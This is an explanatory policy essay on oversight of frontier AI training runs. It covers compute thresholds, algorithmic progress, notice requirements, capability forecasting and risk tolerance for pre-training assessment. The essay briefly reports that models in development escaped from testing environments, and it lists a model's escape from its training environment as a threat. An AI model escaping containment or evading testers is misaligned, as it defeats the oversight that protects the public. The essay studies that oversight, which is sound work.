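# Planning and managing the development of advanced AI: what proportionate oversight of large training runs would require

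## What the call for planning and management asks, and how a large model is trained

Oversight of large training runs covers the checks that companies, outside assessors and governments make while a company builds a powerful AI model, many of them before anyone outside the company can use it. A training run is one continuous use of many chips to set or change a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The demand for such oversight reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 30,000 people signed it.

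### The 2023 letter

The letter builds on a sentence from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference held that year. According to Principle 20, advanced AI could be a profound turning point for all life on the planet and should be "planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". The signatories of the 2023 letter added a factual claim: "this level of planning and management is not happening". As evidence, they cited a race between AI companies to build systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. They offered no survey of what the companies were doing about risk, so their claim was a judgement about the race as a whole.

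The signatories asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the companies did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that other research and the use of systems already on the market would continue. It also conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months.

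Those reforms are the more lasting part of the letter. The signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, a system for tracking highly capable models and large pools of computing power, auditors and certifiers, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. They also asked for ways to mark synthetic content and trace leaked models, and for institutions that could handle economic and political disruption. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

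No company paused. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, though governments had produced a US executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries and the EU AI Act. According to Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were themselves calling for a pause by September 2026.

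Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) and thought it had lost the signatories the trust of the developers they needed to persuade. The Internet Governance Project challenged the letter's premise in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), pointing out that humans were still around after three years of wider use and greater capability. This record is evidence against drawing the line at GPT-4, which companies have since far surpassed. It is weaker evidence against the general principle that care should grow with the stakes.

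It is harder to tell whether the planning is happening now. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine kinds of safety practice that companies were using or considering, including preparations to pause development when a model reaches a danger threshold without the agreed safeguards. By July 2026 four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments of that sort, according to reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which convened the reviewers, has an obvious interest in the question, but the finding concerns the companies' published policies, which anyone can compare.

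### From small experiments to release

Work on a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability, begins with small experiments. Researchers train many small models, compare designs and data, and extrapolate from the results to sizes nobody has yet trained. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this at a small scale with chess models. They trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters (the model's weights), and fitted curves to estimate how well training recipes they had never run would perform. Their largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 150,000 times as large. Models this small pose little danger in themselves, but the stage matters to an overseer because the company settles much of the design here and outsiders see almost none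 of it. Partly for that reason, Anthropic has proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to publish how it divides its computing power.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The average error is called the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong the model will be when pretraining ends.

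During the run, the company periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that point. Staff can test these checkpoints, but they can also be stolen, which makes this the earliest stage at which a large run can lead to serious harm. The UK government recommended risk assessments before development as well as before deployment because a dangerous model can be leaked or stolen even if the company never decides to release it. A model may also be stolen before the company has added important safeguards.

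Reinforcement learning usually comes after a shorter step in which the model trains on worked examples. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan says the results include the ability to solve science problems and write code, as well as the habits of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Pretraining loss does not reflect these results because researchers measure it on the model before either step.

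Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Some think it mostly sharpens what the pretrained model can already do, others that it combines old skills into new ones. Shen and colleagues found some support for both views in their chess models. On easy puzzles, the training strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. For a model of 20 million parameters, the share of computing power that had to go to reinforcement learning for the best results rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. Chess is a narrow domain, and the team's follow-up in mathematics, which used a single model of 1 billion parameters, tested only whether longer pretraining leads to better results later. But if frontier models behave similarly, a dangerous ability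 may first appear well after pretraining has finished, and an overseer who examines only the pretrained model will miss it.

During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use software tools, so its actions can reach real systems if the training environment is badly sealed. The same risk exists during testing, when staff and sometimes outsiders run capability evaluations to find out whether the model can do particular things, especially dangerous ones. Reuters reported in September 2026 that models still in development at OpenAI and other companies had escaped from testing in recent months, but noted that no AI had yet intentionally caused major harm to people.

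Employees then use the model for the company's own code and research, often before any customer has access. This can include work on the model's successor, which could be the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. During internal use, the model may have wide access to the company's systems and face fewer restrictions than a public product would. The UK government named internal deployment, leaks and theft as ways for an unreleased model to cause harm. If a regulator's powers begin only at release, several of the dangerous stages have already passed.

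The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes deploying a system from releasing a model. Before deployment, a company integrates one or more models into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components to GPT-5. Deployment makes the system available for use, while model release gives others access to the underlying model, either through an interface the company controls or as downloadable weights. The company can later close the interface, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

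### How much computing a run takes

The number of operations in a run is the usual measure of its size, and legal compute thresholds rest on it. For a language model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training, counting repeated passes over the same text. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, splits the factor 6 into two parts. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter per token. Learning from the error takes about 4 more, because the software must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the signals passing between layers. Each of these two calculations takes about as much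 work as the prediction, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

The formula leaves out some smaller operations. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a detailed count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 percent higher. Using the wrong value for N can cause a much larger error. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and N should include only the active ones. A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times too much.

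Training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13). A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second would deliver 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second at 40 percent utilisation. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 percent, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Ten thousand such chips would finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of these chips would also take about 29 days.

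An overseer can therefore learn little about the size of a training run from its duration alone. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers who cannot run for longer can add chips or spread the work over several sites. But an outsider who knows the number and type of chips and how many days they were in use can estimate the compute without knowing anything about the model, and can compare that estimate with what the developer declares.

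The operations used in reinforcement learning need to be counted separately. The model uses about 2 × N operations to write each token in an attempt, and training on that token takes about 6 × N more. Whether a published total includes these operations depends on who counted them. Epoch AI, for instance, records later fine-tuning separately from the main figure.

Estimates of training compute can be very uncertain without the developer's cooperation, as they are for GPT-4, the model the letter used as its threshold. When people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute answered that training compute was a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply above some amount of it. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI uses its own estimate for that model as an example of its least certain class, in which the true value may be about 31 times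 higher or lower. A pause defined this way would have required OpenAI to disclose the number first.

### Three readings of "proportionate"

A call for "commensurate" care, or "proportionate" oversight in the more usual legal term, does not specify what the care should be in proportion to. On one reading, oversight should increase with the size of the training run. On another, it should increase with the danger of the resulting model. On a third, the expense and delay of a check must be reasonable relative to the risk it removes.

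The founding documents consider size, danger and the burden of regulation, often side by side. The Future of Life Institute proposed size as the trigger for the pause. But its letter also used danger as a measure, demanding confidence in a system's safety that would "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Principle 21 at Asilomar does the same, asking for planning "commensurate with their expected impact", where "their" refers to the risks. The UK government wanted policies to be "proportionate and based on capabilities", and in the same sentence considered the burden of regulation by warning against stifling innovation.

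Two hypothetical training runs show how much the readings can differ. The first uses 10^26 FLOP and produces a model that generates video. The second uses 10^25 FLOP, much of it in reinforcement learning, and produces a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. If a chip costs $2 an hour, the chips cost about $139 million for the first run and $14 million for the second. Suppose a full outside review costs $5 million for either run.

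An overseer who prioritizes size would concentrate on the video model. One who prioritizes danger would send reviewers to the second developer, even though the review adds 36 percent to that developer's chip bill, and would ask little of the first, whose bill a review would raise by less than 4 percent. One who prioritizes cost would ask what the full review would find that cheaper tests would miss. If $200,000 of automated testing would catch nearly everything the full review would, this overseer would stop there, even with the more dangerous model.

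Among real models, too, the size of a training run is an imperfect guide to danger. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that the strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. Even so, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would let through models that not long ago would have been the most capable in the world.

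Size still has one practical advantage in that a company knows it before the run begins, because it has to choose N, D and the number of chips by then. The company learns how dangerous the model is only as staff test checkpoints, and reinforcement learning can change the answer late. Judging whether a check is worth the burden requires an estimate of that danger. An overseer who must decide before the run whom to examine has little to go on besides size and the developer's own forecasts, but can adjust the demands once test results come in.

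## Deciding which training runs and companies to cover

Lawmakers started with the size of the training run when deciding whom to cover. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above such thresholds must, for instance, publish a safety framework and report incidents. These duties are common to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Lawmakers could also go by how much a company earns or spends, or by what its model can do.

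### Compute, money and capability

A developer can declare its planned compute before training starts, and an inspector can easily check the figure, at least roughly, against the number of chips and days used. Chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in a LessWrong thread started by backslashN, puts the speedup from switching from 16 bits to 8 at about 2 times on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times on the new Rubin generation. An inspector who doesn't know which number format the developer used could misjudge the FLOP count by the same factor.

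*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes other advantages that compute had for regulators. Large runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so officials could find the companies by tracking those supplies. Researchers had also learned to predict roughly how good a pretrained model would be from its compute and data. A high threshold also limited the burden to companies that could afford it. But a compute threshold covers the harmless video model in the earlier example and can miss the model that breaks into software. It also covers wasteful runs by developers who needed several times as many operations as a skilled rival.

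Revenue and spending are even easier to check, because last year's accounts usually exist when a run begins and an official needs no technical knowledge to read them. SB 53 already combines a revenue threshold with a compute threshold, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a similar combination for federal law. Its rules would apply to a developer that trains models above 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

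A spending test alone would include a company that puts a billion dollars into self-driving cars, but it could miss a government laboratory or a well-funded start-up with few customers so far. Accounts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At fourfold annual growth, a company's spending would rise from $433 million to $1 billion in about seven months, possibly before its next annual accounts are due.

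Measured capability is closest to what an overseer cares about, but before a training run it can only be forecast, and some abilities have appeared that nobody forecast. Testing also takes more resources than the other two checks, and an overseer would have to evaluate models to learn which ones deserve evaluation. The EU Act lets the European Commission classify a model by its capabilities as well as by its compute. Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office has the staff to evaluate every model for this purpose, and expects the 10^25 compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.

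A legal capability threshold would also need a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It gives each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, then uses the difference to predict the model's score. The predictions are fairly good overall, but several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A threshold set on the general scale could therefore miss a model that is unusually strong in one dangerous area.

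Scores also depend on the instructions, software tools and computing time that testers give the model. A developer who tests carelessly may therefore report a model as less capable than it is and escape the rules. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, warn that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

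### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that many took far less (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The same article reports Kaplan's forecast that a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research might still stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP. He says this is because better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

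This is a serious problem for the laws in California and New York. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but a rival that never exceeds that threshold has no obligations under that law, however capable its models are. Anthropic had been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, and the disclosure helps its case. The lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules, so its request is hard to dismiss as special pleading.

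The disclosure also affects plans that rely on watching only the largest clusters, the groups of chips that work together on a run. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, asked for reports on clusters with a peak performance above 10^20 FLOP per second, equivalent to 100,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP per second each. A developer training for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation needs only about 32,000 such chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

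BackslashN's example is Plan A, a proposal under which researchers could safely publish better algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier to run and that a pause under Plan A could not last as long.

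Nesov was less pessimistic. Such a plan depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5 was one of the exceptions and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and algorithms discovered since then have cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the compute used for each model.

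There are many chips to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025 equaled about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million of that. Google and Meta account for a large part of the rest. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, the rate assumed in the calculation above, so a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations would use about 1/500 of this worldwide capacity while it ran.

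### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast algorithms improve. They started from a simple relation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability on the paper's scale, and F is its training compute. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average k of 0.168. Models in each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the comparison helps isolate compute's effect. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

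At that rate, a result that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 15 months. The table follows one such result, assuming chips cost $2 an hour.

| Time from now | FLOP needed | Cost of chips | Fixed line at 10^26 | Fixed line at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | $139 million | at the line | covered |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | missed | covered |
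| 15 months | 10^25 | $14 million | missed | at the line |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million | missed | missed |

A fixed threshold thus covers the first developers to reach a result but misses those who reach it later. After a year, about 5,400 chips running for 90 days would be enough to match the result, which is one in 3,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's world total. The later developers are likely to be more numerous, because they can get the same result for a fraction of the price, and on average they may have less money and staff for safety.

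A threshold that fell sixfold a year would keep up with this result, but within two years it would cover runs costing $4 million, which many start-ups could pay for. It would also depend heavily on the rate of improvement, which nobody knows well. Across the three Llama generations, the estimates of Ho and colleagues range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. If the true rate were threefold, reaching the result would still take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and the threshold would cover runs a quarter of that size. If it were twentyfold, reaching the result would take only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the threshold would be eleven times too high. The team also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation can let developers catch up with little compute, so followers may need even less than the central estimate implies.

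Regular revision means the regulator does not have to rely on a single estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given result will fall, provided it sets each threshold low enough to last until the next revision. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, covering a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today until a review one year from now requires a threshold of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP or lower. If the agency then needs six months to change the rule, the threshold has to start at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, reviewed at least once a year. At the sixfold rate, an agency would have three months after an annual review to change the rule before the result could be achieved with less compute than the threshold. The European Commission has a duty to keep the EU criteria up to date, but this is of little use if each update takes two years.

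All of this assumes the aim is to contain a particular dangerous ability. A regulator who wants to keep up with the leading companies, whatever their models can do, would have reason to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. Legislators should say which aim they intend, since the first can require lowering the threshold while the second requires raising it.

### What a count of one pretraining run leaves out

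Even a well-chosen number fails if developers can add capability outside the run it measures. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that their pretraining was about equally strong. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public scale based on the method of Ho and colleagues, they score 127, 142.5 and 149, as 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's data. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower pretraining loss but scores only 137. A rule based only on pretraining would have given GPT-4.5 higher priority for scrutiny than o3.

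Lawmakers can also count the compute used in later stages of training. SB 53 includes the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total. The EU Act refers to cumulative training compute, although Caputo thought the wording might have to be read broadly to cover reasoning models. Counting these stages does not fix the 10^26 threshold, because Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning.

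Linked runs are harder to count. A developer might train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, stop, and later continue from the saved weights for another 6 × 10^24. Each run is below the EU threshold, but their sum is above it. This can happen without any intent to evade. Nesov infers from the published curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining older models. If so, it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways to produce a strong model while staying below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an already trained model.

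A strict rule would add up the compute used to train a model and all the models it was built from, including those that generated some of its training data. Developers would then gain nothing by splitting a training run. But a student project of 10^22 FLOP that used text from a frontier model would have to count that model's entire training compute, and the regulator would have to examine thousands of harmless models. A workable count probably has to include earlier training of the same weights and treat purchased or generated data separately, which would leave a gap for distillation.

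A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses when it runs. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and pick the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that works this way. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but the effect is real, and neither the EU Act nor the revoked US order accounts for it.

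A training threshold cannot easily account for compute used at inference, because the amounts are so small by comparison. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a hundred attempts at a task, at 10,000 tokens each, use 2 × 10^17 FLOP. That is a fifty-millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run. An overseer looking at training totals would never notice it, yet those extra attempts could determine whether the model finds a flaw in a piece of software.

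### Covering companies instead of runs

Because of these gaps, some people argue that regulation should apply to companies rather than to individual runs. A company is easier to identify than a run, and it cannot escape the rules by splitting its training into smaller pieces. It is also responsible for experiments, the security of the weights and the internal use of models, none of which belong to any one run. A regulator who examined one large run would see only a small part of the work that makes models stronger. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. At $2 per chip-hour, the research and development portion would pay for at least 32 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

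Some rules only make sense for companies. For example, California's SB 27, a bill from December 2026, would limit the share of a company's computing power that may go to AI research, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*. That share can't be calculated for a single training run.

The usual reply is that compute is still the only quantity anyone can measure in advance. Revenue figures cover the previous year, and capability results arrive when the model already exists and someone could steal it. An overseer who knows only that a company is large can't tell which of its hundreds of runs to look at this month, but a declared plan for 2 × 10^25 FLOP identifies one. Ansari thinks training thresholds are inadequate as a complete system but still wants to keep them as a first screen. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this reply because a planned run below 10^26 FLOP is no longer much reassurance, though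 a run of that size is still a good reason to look closely.

So it matters how a law combines the tests. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that meet both the compute test and one of the money tests, which spares small companies but keeps the weakness of the compute test. On the sixfold estimate, a company spending $40 billion a year could reproduce today's 10^26 results in about 15 months without any run above 10^25, and the rules would no longer apply to it. Anthropic anticipates this kind of problem and suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capability. It would be simpler to apply basic duties, such as security and incident reports, to any company that meets either test, and to use planned compute and test results to choose the runs that need closer examination.

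A small developer using other people's training methods and rented chips could still stay below every threshold until someone tested its model. The cloud company renting out the chips would probably be the first outsider able to notice. Ansari describes proposals to make such companies identify their large customers and keep records of what those customers use.

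## Judging the risk before a run starts

Once the rules cover a run, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough to start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require a company to complete a risk assessment each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would cover security, monitoring and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), though he thinks Amodei's plans as a whole do not go far enough.

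A full assessment has seven steps. The developer (1) notifies the government of the planned run, (2) forecasts what the model will be able to do, (3) lists the ways it could cause harm, (4) estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, (5) compares these estimates with a risk tolerance, (6) sets safeguards and the conditions for stopping, and (7) decides whether to start. The risk tolerance is the level of risk that the developer or a regulator has decided in advance to accept.

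Apart from the notice, the steps come from ordinary risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Setting the criteria for acceptable risk belongs to planning, before anyone estimates the risk, because a company that picks its tolerance after seeing the estimate can always pick one that the run meets.

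### Notice of a planned run

A notice tells the government about a run while officials can still ask questions about it. To be useful it would need to give:

- the planned start and end of pretraining and of reinforcement learning, with the dates of tests in between;
- the number, type and location of the chips, and the FLOP expected at each stage, including any earlier training of the same weights;
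- the main sources of data, noting anything that bears on danger, such as collections of software exploits or text written by a stronger model;
- the capability the developer expects, as a range of scores on named tests, and the method behind the forecast.

Officials can check some of these entries against each other. Suppose a developer declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips over 60 days. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so an official could ask what the remaining capacity is for. The data and the expected capability are harder to verify, but after the run the regulator can compare the written forecast with the results and learn how far to trust the developer's next one.

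Much of the information in a notice about a planned training run is commercially sensitive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published pretraining losses for models the company had already built and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A rival could learn more from the start date and chip count of the next model, which is a reason to file notices confidentially and publish a summary later. A duty to notify doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a run, and creating that power would take separate legislation.

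Experts do not expect notice alone to reduce risk much. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 safety measures drawn from the literature. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk if developers adopted it. The table shows the percentage who somewhat or strongly agreed for three of the measures.

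| Measure | CBRN | Critical sectors | Bias and discrimination | Democratic processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration of large training runs | 46 | 42 | 34 | 32 |
| Risk assessment before development | 66 | 61 | 53 | 55 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 86 | 82 | 78 | 70 |

Pre-registration was among the four lowest-rated measures for every kind of risk, probably because a government doesn't reduce risk by learning of a run unless it then acts. The low ratings are not explained by feasibility, since at least 91 percent of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible. Nor are they explained by the researchers' hostility to the idea, since three of the six worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had itself called for tracking large pools of computing power.

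The gap between the second and third rows is more of a problem for the case for assessment before a run. The experts may have reasoned that an assessor can examine much more once a model is finished. They also answered in 2024, before models still in development had escaped from testing at several companies. Only 8 percent of them worked in industry. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, so the percentages describe opinions about well-run versions of these measures.

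### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

To forecast a large run, researchers fit a curve to the losses of the small models they have already trained with the same recipe. A common form is:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. A and α describe how quickly L approaches E.

Suppose runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, four-fifths as much. If the pattern holds, two more tenfold increases will lower it by about 0.13 and 0.10, so a run of 10^25 FLOP should end near 2.11. Small errors in the measured losses grow in the forecast. If the third loss had been 2.35, the same calculation would have given 2.15. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in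 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki sees four difficulties in using loss as a common measure, one of which is that the floor, the lowest loss that more compute could reach, is unknown.

The researchers then need to turn the predicted loss into predicted abilities. They can plot the test scores of existing models against their losses and read off the score at a loss of 2.11. This works tolerably for broad averages over many tasks but badly for a single dangerous skill, because the loss is an average over all the text. If finding a certain kind of software flaw affects one token in 100,000, and the error on those tokens falls from 5 to zero, the overall loss falls by only 0.00005, which is too small a change to see on the curve.

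Skills that take many steps can also appear abruptly, even when the model improves steadily. Suppose an attack on a computer network requires 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in 0.5 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it succeeds in 8 percent of attempts, at 98 percent in 36 percent, and at 99 percent in 61 percent. A forecaster who counts only completed attacks would see almost no successes until shortly before the model gains the ability. Scoring each step separately gives earlier warning, provided the testers know what the steps are and the model does not find a shorter route.

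The curve also leaves out the capability that reinforcement learning adds, as it did for OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Developers can fit separate curves for reinforcement learning, as Shen and colleagues did with small chess models. Epoch AI notes that different training techniques turn compute into capability at different rates, so a curve fitted to one technique predicts the results of another poorly.

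Extrapolating from earlier generations of models is riskier still, because the training recipe changes between them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the losses that OpenAI published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Extending the old trend for six months from that February would have predicted a fall of 0.011, whereas the new rate gives 0.078. Capability scores had a similar break two years earlier, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that frontier models' scores on its own index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

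A regulator would also struggle to compare forecasts from different companies. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage explains. Larsen and colleagues add that developers can manipulate the number. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would make it look less capable than it is. A regulator would therefore learn most from the expected loss in a notice by comparing it with the same company's earlier losses on the same text.

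With errors of this size, the upper end of the forecast matters more than the middle. A developer who expects an 8 percent success rate on the 50-step attack, but cannot rule out 36 percent, should have safeguards ready for a 36 percent rate before the run begins.

### Harms, likelihood and tolerance

Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use and the boundaries of the system around it. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and before training it is not yet part of any system. Ziosi and colleagues think methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on prompts, software tools and the systems that others build around them. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

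Assessing a training run is easier if the assessor starts with the ways it could cause harm outside the company: theft of a checkpoint, a model's escape from its training environment, and misuse or premature use of the model by the company's own staff. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds theft of the training methods, which could let others build a dangerous model even if the company never finishes its own. For each of these, the assessor estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

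Those estimates are of little use until the assessor can compare them with a tolerance. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", which is too vague to serve as one. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a developer's training runs lead to a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 deaths. If the developer plans 20 runs that year and divides the tolerance equally among them, each run may carry a risk of up to 1 in 200,000.

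To show by tests alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a run meets this limit of 1 in 200,000, a developer would need about 600,000 independent trials without a failure. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one trial fails, the total number of trials needed rises to about 950,000.

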